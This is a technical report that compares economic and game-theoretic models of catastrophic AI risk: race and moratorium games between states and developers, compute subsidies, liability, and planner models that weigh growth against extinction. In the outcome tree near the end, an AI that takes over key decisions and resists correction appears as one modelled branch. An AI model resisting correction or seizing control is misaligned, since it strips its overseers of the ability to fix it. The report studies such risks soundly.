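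A safety measure can change some outcomes and not others, so an analyst has to recalculate *q* from the full list of outcomes. Suppose a system has a 4 percent chance of causing total loss and a 15 percent chance of partial failure. An emergency shutdown procedure would turn half of the total losses into partial failures. Better testing would prevent half of the partial failures but none of the total losses.

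| | Total loss | Partial failure | *q* if partial failure destroys 40% | *q* if partial failure destroys 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 4% | 15% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Emergency shutdown | 2% | 17% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Better testing | 4% | 7.5% | 7% | 4.4% |

Someone who puts the loss from partial failure at 40 percent should choose testing, and someone who puts it at 5 percent should choose the shutdown procedure. Neither could tell how much either measure would help if they knew only that *q* starts at 10 percent. Probabilities alone are enough if every disaster on the list is equally bad. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* gives the example of counting each threat only if it causes human extinction, and notes that some studies use lower levels of severity.

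### The 2026 moratorium model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, from May 2026, models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It treats defeat and catastrophe as separate outcomes and allows catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. It can still win, but a racing rival has an advantage.

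A safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states, whichever one causes it. The expected utility of state *i* against state *j* is

P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on σ (sigma), which the paper describes as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. But one state always wins in the formula. A larger σ only makes the winner harder to predict, as does the luck that Emery-Xu and colleagues added to the 2013 model.

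When two states are equally capable, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. In this case, the paper's formulas imply that a state does better to pause when *C* is above about 1.6 if its rival pauses, but only when *C* is above about 8.9 if its rival races.

When *C* is below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both pausing and both racing are equilibria, so the result depends on whether the states trust each other. Above 8.9, both pause. A large gap in capability can produce another result, called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races. With a gap of 0.2, this happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

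Reducing the winner's advantage makes pausing easier. With *W* = 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping *W* at 1 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting safety then gives a smaller advantage.

The main result is that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest if the cost of losing control is high enough. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes as evidence that governments may be moving in this direction. In a 2023 poll, 61 percent of Americans believed that AI poses risks to humanity. But people may worry more because they think a catastrophe is more likely or because they think it would be worse. In the model, the probability stays at 15 percent and all of the change is in *C*.

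### When one state fears disaster more

The equivalence argument works well for each state separately. The 15 percent is meant to cover disasters ranging from permanent loss of human control to extinction. Suppose extinction accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points and a lesser disaster for the other 10, and state A values them at −10 and −1. The average loss is (5 × 10 + 10 × 1)/15 = 4, so state A will make the same choices as it would if there were only one kind of disaster, with *C* = 4.

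State B agrees with all the probabilities but values both disasters at −1, so its *C* is 1. B races whatever A does, because its *C* is below 1.6. A then races too, because its *C* of 4 is below 8.9. The only equilibrium is therefore a race. A modeller who gave both states the average *C* of 2.5 would wrongly conclude that they could sustain a moratorium if they trusted each other.

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) explains which simplifications are safe in any game. A modeller can safely rescale a player's payoffs, as with a lone planner, and can also add amounts that depend only on what the other players do. Tewolde proved that no other method that changes each payoff separately preserves the equilibria of every game. Expressing each state's payoffs in terms of its own equivalent probability is one of these safe changes. Replacing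 two different losses with a shared average generally isn't safe, although it may be harmless in a particular game.

Each state's thresholds in the moratorium model depend only on its own cost, *C*, so a state whose cost is high enough will still pause. But a stable moratorium between equal states requires both costs to be above 1.6, so it depends on the less worried state. If A's cost rises to 10 while B's stays at 1, A pauses and B races. This outcome is Subversion, which can't happen between equally capable states with these numbers if they share a single cost. Much of the paper's evidence of rising concern comes from the United States, including the polls and an executive order by President Biden, and shows little about how a rival government sees the danger. The paper leaves the case where states hold different beliefs about the cost for future work.

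Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make the same simplification in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the research organisation RAND. They combine misuse of AI, loss of control and instability between great powers into one number, *c*, for the harm both countries suffer if either speeds up development. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*, and a careful country has a chance *x* of beating a hasty one. When both countries are careful, neither gains by speeding up if *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

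With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, for example, the threshold is 1.8. If one country puts *c* at 3 and the other at 1, the less worried country speeds up. The more worried one then does the same, because it will bear *c* anyway and would rather be first. Abraham and colleagues therefore say that cooperation requires a shared assessment of the risks. The countries would also have to agree on what *c* contains to judge a treaty that reduced only one part of it. A treaty that made war less likely but did nothing about misuse would lower *c* most for the country that feared war most.

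## Who causes the disaster and who suffers it

In the RAND model, both countries suffer the harm *c* if either one speeds up. This involves two assumptions, one about who can cause a disaster and one about who suffers from it, and a modeller can change either separately. Perhaps any of ten AI companies could cause a disaster, or only the company that wins the race could. In both cases, the damage might be limited to the company responsible or reach everyone. A catastrophe probability doesn't distinguish between these situations, although developers have different incentives in each.

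### Everyone's mistakes or only the winner's

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, compare two answers to the question of who can cause a disaster. Each developer in their model buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety odds = *A* × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

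The safety odds are the chance that a developer's system is safe divided by the chance that it isn't, so odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance that it is safe. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how much extra compute helps. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety odds. When θ is 0, performance doesn't affect the odds, and when θ is negative, more powerful systems are easier to make safe.

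A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize of 1 and the others get 0. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses an amount *d*, whoever caused it.

The model calculates the chance of disaster using an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the developers' separate safety levels into one overall figure. Under the rule of independent risks, every developer can cause a disaster, so the overall chance of safety is the product of their individual chances. Under the winner-only rule, it is the average of their individual chances, weighted by how likely each developer is to win. If there are five developers and each is 90 percent safe, the overall chance of safety is about 59 percent under the first rule and 90 percent under the second.

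| Number of developers | Overall safety, independent risks | Overall safety, winner only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

When some developers are safer than others, who wins can also matter. Suppose a developer that is 99 percent safe has an 80 percent chance of beating one that is 50 percent safe. Overall safety is about 89 percent under the winner-only rule and just under 50 percent if the risks are independent. Raising the safer developer's chance of winning would help only under the winner-only rule. In Polborn's 2025 model, where the least careful player sets the risk for everyone, overall safety would be 50 percent.

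Independence is a strong assumption too. If ten companies all rely on the same faulty safety test, their systems will tend to fail together, and the chance that none of them fails could be much closer to 90 percent than to 35 percent.

The rule also affects how much a developer gains from being careful. Under the winner-only rule, if a developer has chance *q* of winning, making its system one percentage point safer is worth *q*(1 + *d*) hundredths of the prize, because its safety matters only if it wins. With independent risks and one rival, the gain is (*q* + *d*) hundredths times the rival's chance of being safe, because the developer can cause a disaster even if it loses. For two equal developers that are each 90 percent safe, with *d* = 1, the gain is 1 hundredth of the prize under the winner-only rule and 1.35 hundredths with independent risks.

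An example with illustrative numbers shows the combined effect. Two identical developers pay 1 per unit of compute, *d* is 1, and θ is 0. Performance is the square root of the compute used for it, and the safety odds are ten times the square root of the compute used for safety. In equilibrium, each developer is about 75 percent safe under the winner-only rule, and overall safety is also 75 percent. With independent risks, each developer is about 76 percent safe, but overall safety is 58 percent. The developers are slightly more careful when both can cause a disaster, but not enough to offset the extra danger.

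### Compute prices and subsidies

Jensen and colleagues asked whether a government or a cloud provider could make a race safer by changing the price of compute. Their equations have no simple solution, so they used a computer to find the equilibrium for many combinations of values. They describe the resulting claims as robust observations, not mathematical proofs. Two of the claims hold under both rules, and two depend on which rule applies.

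| Policy | Independent risks | Winner only |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the price for two identical developers | Safer if and only if θ is above α/β | Same |
| Give one developer a very large subsidy | Overall safety approaches 100% | Same |
| Subsidise the developer that is better at producing performance, not its rival | Worse if θ is low, better if θ is high enough | Better if and only if θ is above −1 |
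| Subsidise the developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve, not its rival | Not reliably better | Better if their beliefs differ enough |

The claim about prices depends on whether performance grows faster than safety. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples both kinds of spending, which doubles its performance. If θ is 0, its safety odds also double. If θ is 2, expensive compute is an advantage, because the extra performance divides the doubled odds by four. The odds are then half what they were, and a system that was 90 percent safe becomes 82 percent safe.

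A small subsidy to one developer can make a race more dangerous. But if the subsidy is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes the prize has a fixed size. A developer that values better performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it even without rivals.

With independent risks, the equations also imply that the effect of subsidizing one developer depends on whether θ is above 0, which the paper doesn't mention. The developer without the subsidy can still cause a disaster. If θ is above 0, this risk is small, because a developer that has given up competing builds a weak system that is easy to make safe. If θ is 0, being weak doesn't make the system safer. In the example above, even an unlimited subsidy to one developer would raise overall safety from 58 to only about 75 percent, because the other developer would still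 be 75 percent safe.

Which developer to subsidise depends on the rule because a subsidy also affects the rival. When θ is low, subsidising the stronger developer widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to neglect safety, which does more damage if the weaker developer can cause a disaster without winning. When θ is high, the subsidy relieves the stronger developer of competitive pressure, so it can spend more on safety. If θ is very high, no subsidy is better still, at least compared with the moderate subsidy in the paper's illustration, which halves one developer's price.

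In the last row of the table, one developer underestimates how hard safety is. Under the winner-only rule, subsidizing its more realistic rival makes the overconfident developer less likely to win, so its mistakes matter less. With independent risks, the overconfident developer can still cause a disaster after losing. Even under the winner-only rule, subsidizing a rival that is only slightly more realistic can reduce safety.

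Developers can also differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Jensen and colleagues find that it is often safer to subsidise the less worried developer, because a worried developer gives up less safety to keep up with a subsidised rival than a less worried one does.

### A race in which risk-takers lose their own gains

By contrast, the main version of the race in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that when a developer ignores safety, it may lose everything it has earned but its rivals lose nothing. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) defend this assumption in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* by arguing that a climate disaster would harm everyone, whereas the risks from AI fall more on individual developers and users.

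Two developers race through a series of rounds towards a large prize. In each round, a developer plays Safe or Unsafe. Playing Safe costs money, and playing Unsafe multiplies the developer's speed by *k*, where *k* > 1. Both also earn income in every round, and the faster one earns more. A developer that always plays Unsafe loses all its gains with probability *p*, which falls to *p*/2 if it plays Unsafe half the time. There may also be a chance in each round that someone exposes an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing for that round.

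The model has three strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, and a "conditionally safe" strategy that starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move. The 100 simulated developers tend to imitate those with higher payoffs rather than calculate the best choice. Han and colleagues then calculate which strategies become common.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Suppose *k* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.6, and measure payoffs as a share of the prize, adjusted so that a developer gains by finishing sooner. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers get 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 each. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the safe one gets nothing. Against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals, Unsafe earns 0.45 on average and Safe earns 0.25. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads,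 even though all the developers would be better off if everyone were safe.

In general, developers as a group do better with safety if *p* is above 1 − 1/*k*, but safety spreads without regulation only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*k*). When *k* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, which gives three zones:

- Above 78 percent, the risk is high enough to make developers careful without regulation.
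- Between 33 and 78 percent, regulation that makes them careful leaves them better off.
- Below 33 percent, they do better by taking the risk, so a rule requiring safety would hold back useful innovation.

With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because there is more likely to be an unsafe developer that beats the others.

The model measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff, and its case against regulation at low risk depends on leaving everyone else out. Suppose we extend the model so that outsiders lose *h* times as much in each disaster as the risk-taker does. Safety is then better for society if *p* is above (1 − 1/*k*)/(1 + *h*). With *k* = 1.5, this threshold falls from 33 percent to 17 percent if *h* is 1, and to 3 percent if *h* is 9. The developers' incentives don't change, so they still play Unsafe whenever *p* is below 78 percent. If *h* is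 9, regulation is therefore needed in most of the range where it had seemed excessive.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. Han and colleagues find that developers in such a race may be too cautious and that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. With their standard values and no monitoring, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when *p* is below 50 percent. But the conditionally safe strategy can already displace the unsafe one when *p* is above 25 percent.

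This gap between 25 and 50 percent comes from a questionable feature of the payoffs. A conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe rival plays Unsafe in every round after the first, but in the payoff table it runs no risk of losing its gains. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would also be 50 percent.

In the paper's supplement, when an unsafe developer has a disaster, a safe rival also loses a share γ (gamma) of its own payoff. In a short race, this changes almost nothing, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has hardly any gains to lose. In a long race, where both have been earning money throughout, sharing the harm makes unsafe behaviour more common, because developers gain less from caution when it doesn't protect them from a rival's disaster. Raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the conditionally safe strategy's threshold from 25 to 50 percent.

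Regulators would need to know which zone they are in, but data on the risk are usually scarce, especially early in a technology's development (*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, 2022). The 2020 paper suggests that rewards can be less harmful than punishments when the risk is uncertain. There, safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge. Punishment can hold back innovation that would have been worth the risk, and in several scenarios rewards avoid this problem by making safe developers faster. Regulation may also be less necessary if a few developers have many more competitors than the rest. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe behaviour in simulated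 networks of this kind.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the game on 338 people. Choosing Unsafe advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a higher immediate payoff. But a player who won or tied could then lose everything, with a probability that depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

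In theory, players should start with Unsafe when the maximum risk is 60 percent and with Safe when it is 90 percent. In practice, the researchers found no significant difference between these two groups. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of that participant choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. Participants tended to be more careful when they were ahead. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the patterns don't prove that one player's move caused the other's. The game also tested only private losses, so it can't show how people would behave if one player's failure harmed both.

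### A disaster that nobody escapes

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the opposite assumption to the evolutionary race game. If either of two players deploys an unsafe AGI, both suffer the same loss, *D*. The AGI is safe with probability π and is then worth *V*. Deploying it costs *I*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

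follower: −(1 − π)*D*

A player prefers leading to following when *V* is above *I*/π, whatever the size of the loss *D*, because *D* lowers both payoffs equally. Suppose *I* is 1, π is 0.8, *D* is 10 and *V* is 2. The leader expects 1.6 − 2 − 1 = −1.4 and the follower expects −2, so each player would rather lead, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed the AGI. Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that firms may race towards an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off.

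The table shows how valuable a safe AGI must be before different decision-makers would deploy it, with *I* = 1 and π = 0.8.

| Loss to each player, *D* | Player who fears being second | Player with no rival | Planner who counts both players' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

A worse disaster enlarges the suicide region because it raises the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile but not the value at which players deploy. The planner's threshold is higher than that of a player with no rival because the planner also counts the harm to the other player. This effect is related to what Gan calls the hazard externality.

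Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides not to launch a first strike can expect to avoid a nuclear war, so the more destructive that war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In the AGI race, waiting offers no protection, because the rival's AGI is just as dangerous.

The prospect of a worse disaster may even lead a player to launch sooner if it believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of safety at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, its threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.625 with *D* = 10. With *D* = 20, it would launch an AGI of any value.

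The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will certainly deploy if the player waits. Tan's model describes a race already under way, whereas players in the RAND model can still decide whether to race. If we add a chance *h* that the rival also holds back and nothing happens, the threshold becomes (*I* + *h*(1 − π)*D*)/π. With *D* = 100, even a 10 percent chance that the rival holds back triples the threshold, from 1.25 to 3.75. The size of the disaster therefore matters whenever a player has some chance of avoiding it by waiting.

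Players in Tan's model also can't choose how carefully to build their systems, only when to deploy them. In Jensen and colleagues' model, everyone shares the disaster too, but a larger *d* gives each developer a stronger reason to spend on safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that face a common danger and can adjust their speed continuously. It finds that when the danger is high enough, slowing down together is an equilibrium and racing at full speed isn't.

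Tan's main remedy is private liability, a penalty that only the player who deploys the AGI pays, so unlike *D* it doesn't cancel out. To make a player wait as long as the planner would, the penalty has to be 2*D*, the sum of both players' losses. It has to include the player's own loss because that loss doesn't otherwise affect its decision, since it would lose the same amount if its rival went first. If a disaster would also cause outsiders a loss of *E*, the penalty would have to be 2*D* + *E*.

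Nobody could collect such a penalty after human extinction, so Tan proposes that developers post collateral before they deploy. They would lose it if they launched without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This doesn't match Tan's equation, in which they lose it only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If they were certain to lose it after an uncertified launch, the necessary amount would be 2(1 − π)*D*, which is 4 instead of 20 when *D* is 10 and π is 0.8. Even so, no company or government could post collateral on the scale of global ruin. Tan considers liability most useful for severe disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and notes that smaller penalties would still delay deployment somewhat.

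The other remedy is to share the prize. With *D* = 10, the follower would have to receive 40 percent of the value of a safe AGI for the players to be as patient as the planner. With *D* = 100, the follower would need about 49 percent.

Tan also doubts that a limited disaster would serve as a warning and slow the race. If players merely learned that *D* was larger than they had thought, their threshold wouldn't change. A warning would help if it persuaded governments to introduce liability or prize-sharing. It could also help by making each player more confident that the other would hold back, a possibility the model leaves out.

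### If the losers escape

The following derivation, which is original to this report, extends the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues to cases between private harm and shared ruin. As in their model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and a disaster leaves the winner with 0. But here the losing teams keep a value *w* after a disaster. No team knows any team's capability, including its own.

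If every team has safety level *s*, a winner expects *s* and a loser expects *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*w*, where *e* is enmity. Winning instead of losing is therefore worth *se* − (1 − *s*)*w*. As before, a small cut in safety of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the maximum capability, and has an expected loss of ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

(*se* − (1 − *s*)*w*)/μ = 1/*n*

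*s* = (μ/*n* + *w*)/(*e* + *w*)

or full safety if μ is at least *en*. The table shows the results for *e* = 1 and μ = 1.

| Value that losers keep, *w* | Safety level, two teams | Safety level, ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Teams become more careful as *w* rises because losing becomes less bad. With two teams at a safety level of 0.5, winning is worth 0.5 more than losing if *w* is 0, but only 0.25 more if *w* is 0.5. A team that cuts safety and wins still faces the same extra risk, so cutting safety to get ahead is no longer worthwhile.

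When a disaster left everyone, including the winner, with half the maximum value, teams became less careful instead, because a careless winner had less to lose. A modeller who knew only that disasters had become milder couldn't predict whether teams would become more or less careful.

The derivation also helps explain why sharing the harm made so little difference in Han and colleagues' short race. A safe developer that lost the race had almost nothing left, so *w* was close to zero whether or not it escaped the disaster.

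### Liability, regulation and agreements

If a disaster harms everyone equally, liability adds a loss that a careless developer could have avoided by waiting. Liability matters less when developers already bear all the harm themselves, although a penalty could still help in the middle zone of the evolutionary game, where competition makes them unsafe. The effect also depends on who receives the money. If a failed winner had to compensate its rivals, *w* would rise and the teams would be more careful. But a losing team would rather see its rival fail than succeed whenever *w* is greater than 1 − *e*, so compensation could also discourage companies from sharing safety research or warning each other about flaws.

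Regulators who can't supervise everyone need to know who can cause a disaster. Suppose ten developers are each 90 percent safe, one of them has an 80 percent chance of winning, and a regulator makes that one completely safe. If only the winner can cause a disaster, overall safety rises from 90 to 98 percent. If any of the ten can cause one independently, overall safety rises only from 35 to 39 percent, and the regulator would have to reach the other nine as well.

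Developers have to want an agreement, and they gain most from one when a disaster would hurt them all. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, a pact to choose full safety doubles each team's expected utility if *w* is 0, as before. It adds only about 0.08 if *w* is 0.5, and nothing if *w* is 1. In the last case, neither team has a reason to sign, even though the race has a 25 percent chance of ending in a disaster that may harm people outside it.

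## Economic growth against extinction, and outcomes in between

A planner who acts for everyone has no rivals to beat, unlike a developer in a race, but still has to decide how much danger to accept for faster economic growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published as a working paper in 2023 and as a journal article in 2024. In his model, either people become much richer or everyone dies.

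### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate *g* for as long as people use an AI system, and the system has a hazard rate of δ (delta). After *T* years, the chance that everyone is still alive is *e*^(−δ*T*). The planner chooses *T* to maximise

*e*^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*)

where *c* is the consumption reached after *T* years, *u*(*c*) is the yearly utility of consuming that much, and death has a utility of 0. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk happen at once, and consumption then stays constant.

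Running the AI slightly longer raises utility at a rate of *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of a little extra consumption. It also loses utility at a rate of δ × *u*(*c*), because everyone might die. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. If *g* is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, both invented for illustration, the right-hand side is 10. The planner therefore runs the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10 years of consumption.

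How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter.

With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the planner stops. That takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the chance of extinction has reached 4 percent. If the hazard rate is 2 percent a year instead of 1, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never starts.

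Poorer people have more to gain. With γ = 2 and a hazard rate of 1 percent, the same formula implies that someone who consumes half the average would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 percent chance of extinction.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. If people survive, consumption grows faster forever. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept when the alternative is 2 percent annual growth without the AI.

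| Curvature, γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption makes little difference in the lower rows because utility has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1. With γ = 2, a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would also provide part of that gain without any risk.

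This limit doesn't apply to longer lives. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and each added year is worth at least 6. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the planner can compare the two directly. If the same number of people are born every year and all generations count equally, doubling life expectancy would justify up to a 50 percent risk of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares extinction with ordinary deaths in a 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

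This comparison depends on adding up individual lives. For Jones's planner, a disaster certain to kill 10 percent of people is exactly as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, although humanity could recover from the first disaster but not from extinction. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that adopting their view could lower the acceptable risk.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

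Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much making it safer would be worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP.

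The right amount to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. If society spends *x*, the remaining risk of extinction is

δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ*e*^(−*kx*))

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ (phi) is the share of it that money can remove, and *k* measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and comes in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

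| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The benefit of spending depends on the product of the risk, the share of it that spending can remove, and the value of what would be lost, so halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of a life. This supports Aarne and Petrie's argument that a model can treat a milder disaster as a less likely one. But the total probability is not enough to set a budget. In the table, the same 1 percent risk justifies spending 5.9 or 20.8 percent of GDP, depending on how much of that risk money can remove.

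Nobody knows most of these quantities, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations, mainly because the risk was very low or spending could do little to reduce it.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that governments value protection from extinction this highly. NASA's asteroid defence programme may have halved the danger from asteroids. Chevalier takes this to mean that it lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. At a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use. One possible reason is that each country can leave others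 to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

Chevalier's calculation merges partial and total disasters, because about 40 percent of the danger comes from asteroids that would destroy only a city. If such a strike killed a million people instead of the whole population, the implied value of a life would rise to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's figure.

### A tree of outcomes

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for more than two outcomes. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and assign a probability to each of four events:

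- *p*₁: transformative AI arrives.
- *p*₂: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*₄: if its goals are good at first, it resists correction when they later turn out to be harmful. Growiec and Prettner call such an AI non-corrigible.

The catastrophe probability is then

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

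The first term is the chance of immediate extinction and the second is the chance of later extinction. If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the terms are 12.5 and 6.25 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. In another of their examples, *p*₁ = 1, *p*₂ = *p*₃ = 0.3 and *p*₄ = 0.5, so the terms are 9 and 10.5 percent, for a total of about 20 percent. The totals are almost equal, but the chance that people remain in charge of a world with transformative AI is 25 percent in the first example and 70 percent in the second.

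To value an outcome, Growiec and Prettner add up utility over all future years. They multiply each year's utility by the chance that humanity is still alive and reduce it by a discount rate, so that later years count for less. Yearly utility is

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

or log *C* when γ is 1. *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, so living at subsistence has the same utility as being dead, which is 0.

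The next table shows the value of each outcome as a percentage of the value of the best one. The percentages come from the paper's formulas, with a discount rate of 3 percent and annual growth of 30 percent after an AI takeover and 1.75 percent without one.

| Outcome | Probability | Value if γ = 1 | Value if γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance under an aligned, corrigible AI | *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄) | 100% | 100% |
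| No AI takeover | 1 − *p*₁*p*₂ | 55% | 99.7% |
| Abundance for 50 years, then extinction | *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄ | 62% | 78% |
| Immediate extinction | *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ | 0% | 0% |

With logarithmic utility, 50 years of abundance followed by extinction are worth more than a safe future of ordinary growth, because consumption would rise about three-million-fold in those 50 years. With γ = 1.5, people today already have almost all the utility that consumption can provide, so a planner has very little reason to risk extinction for faster growth.

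Growiec and Prettner consider γ = 1.5 realistic. With that value, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction (misprinted in one passage of the paper as 0.0028 percent). If extinction came after 50 years instead, the planner would accept up to a 1.2 percent chance of it, even with a further 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction. A 1 percent catastrophe probability could therefore justify either stopping or going ahead, depending on when the catastrophe would happen.

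The model can also include a danger that builds up as the economy grows. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the AI. If it levels off, the planner accepts a long-run rate of at most about 0.009 percent a year.

Patience can make a planner more tolerant of extinction on one branch of the tree and less tolerant on another. With logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34 to 88 percent, because the planner cares more about the enormous wealth of the distant future. But it also moves the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction from 30 to 267 years after the takeover.

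### How much the answer depends on bounded utility

The 0.28 percent limit is far below Jones's limits for similar curvatures, mainly because an extra year of life is worth much more in Growiec and Prettner's model. Their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence, as if someone consuming $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. The last column of the table shows their limits recalculated with Jones's figure.

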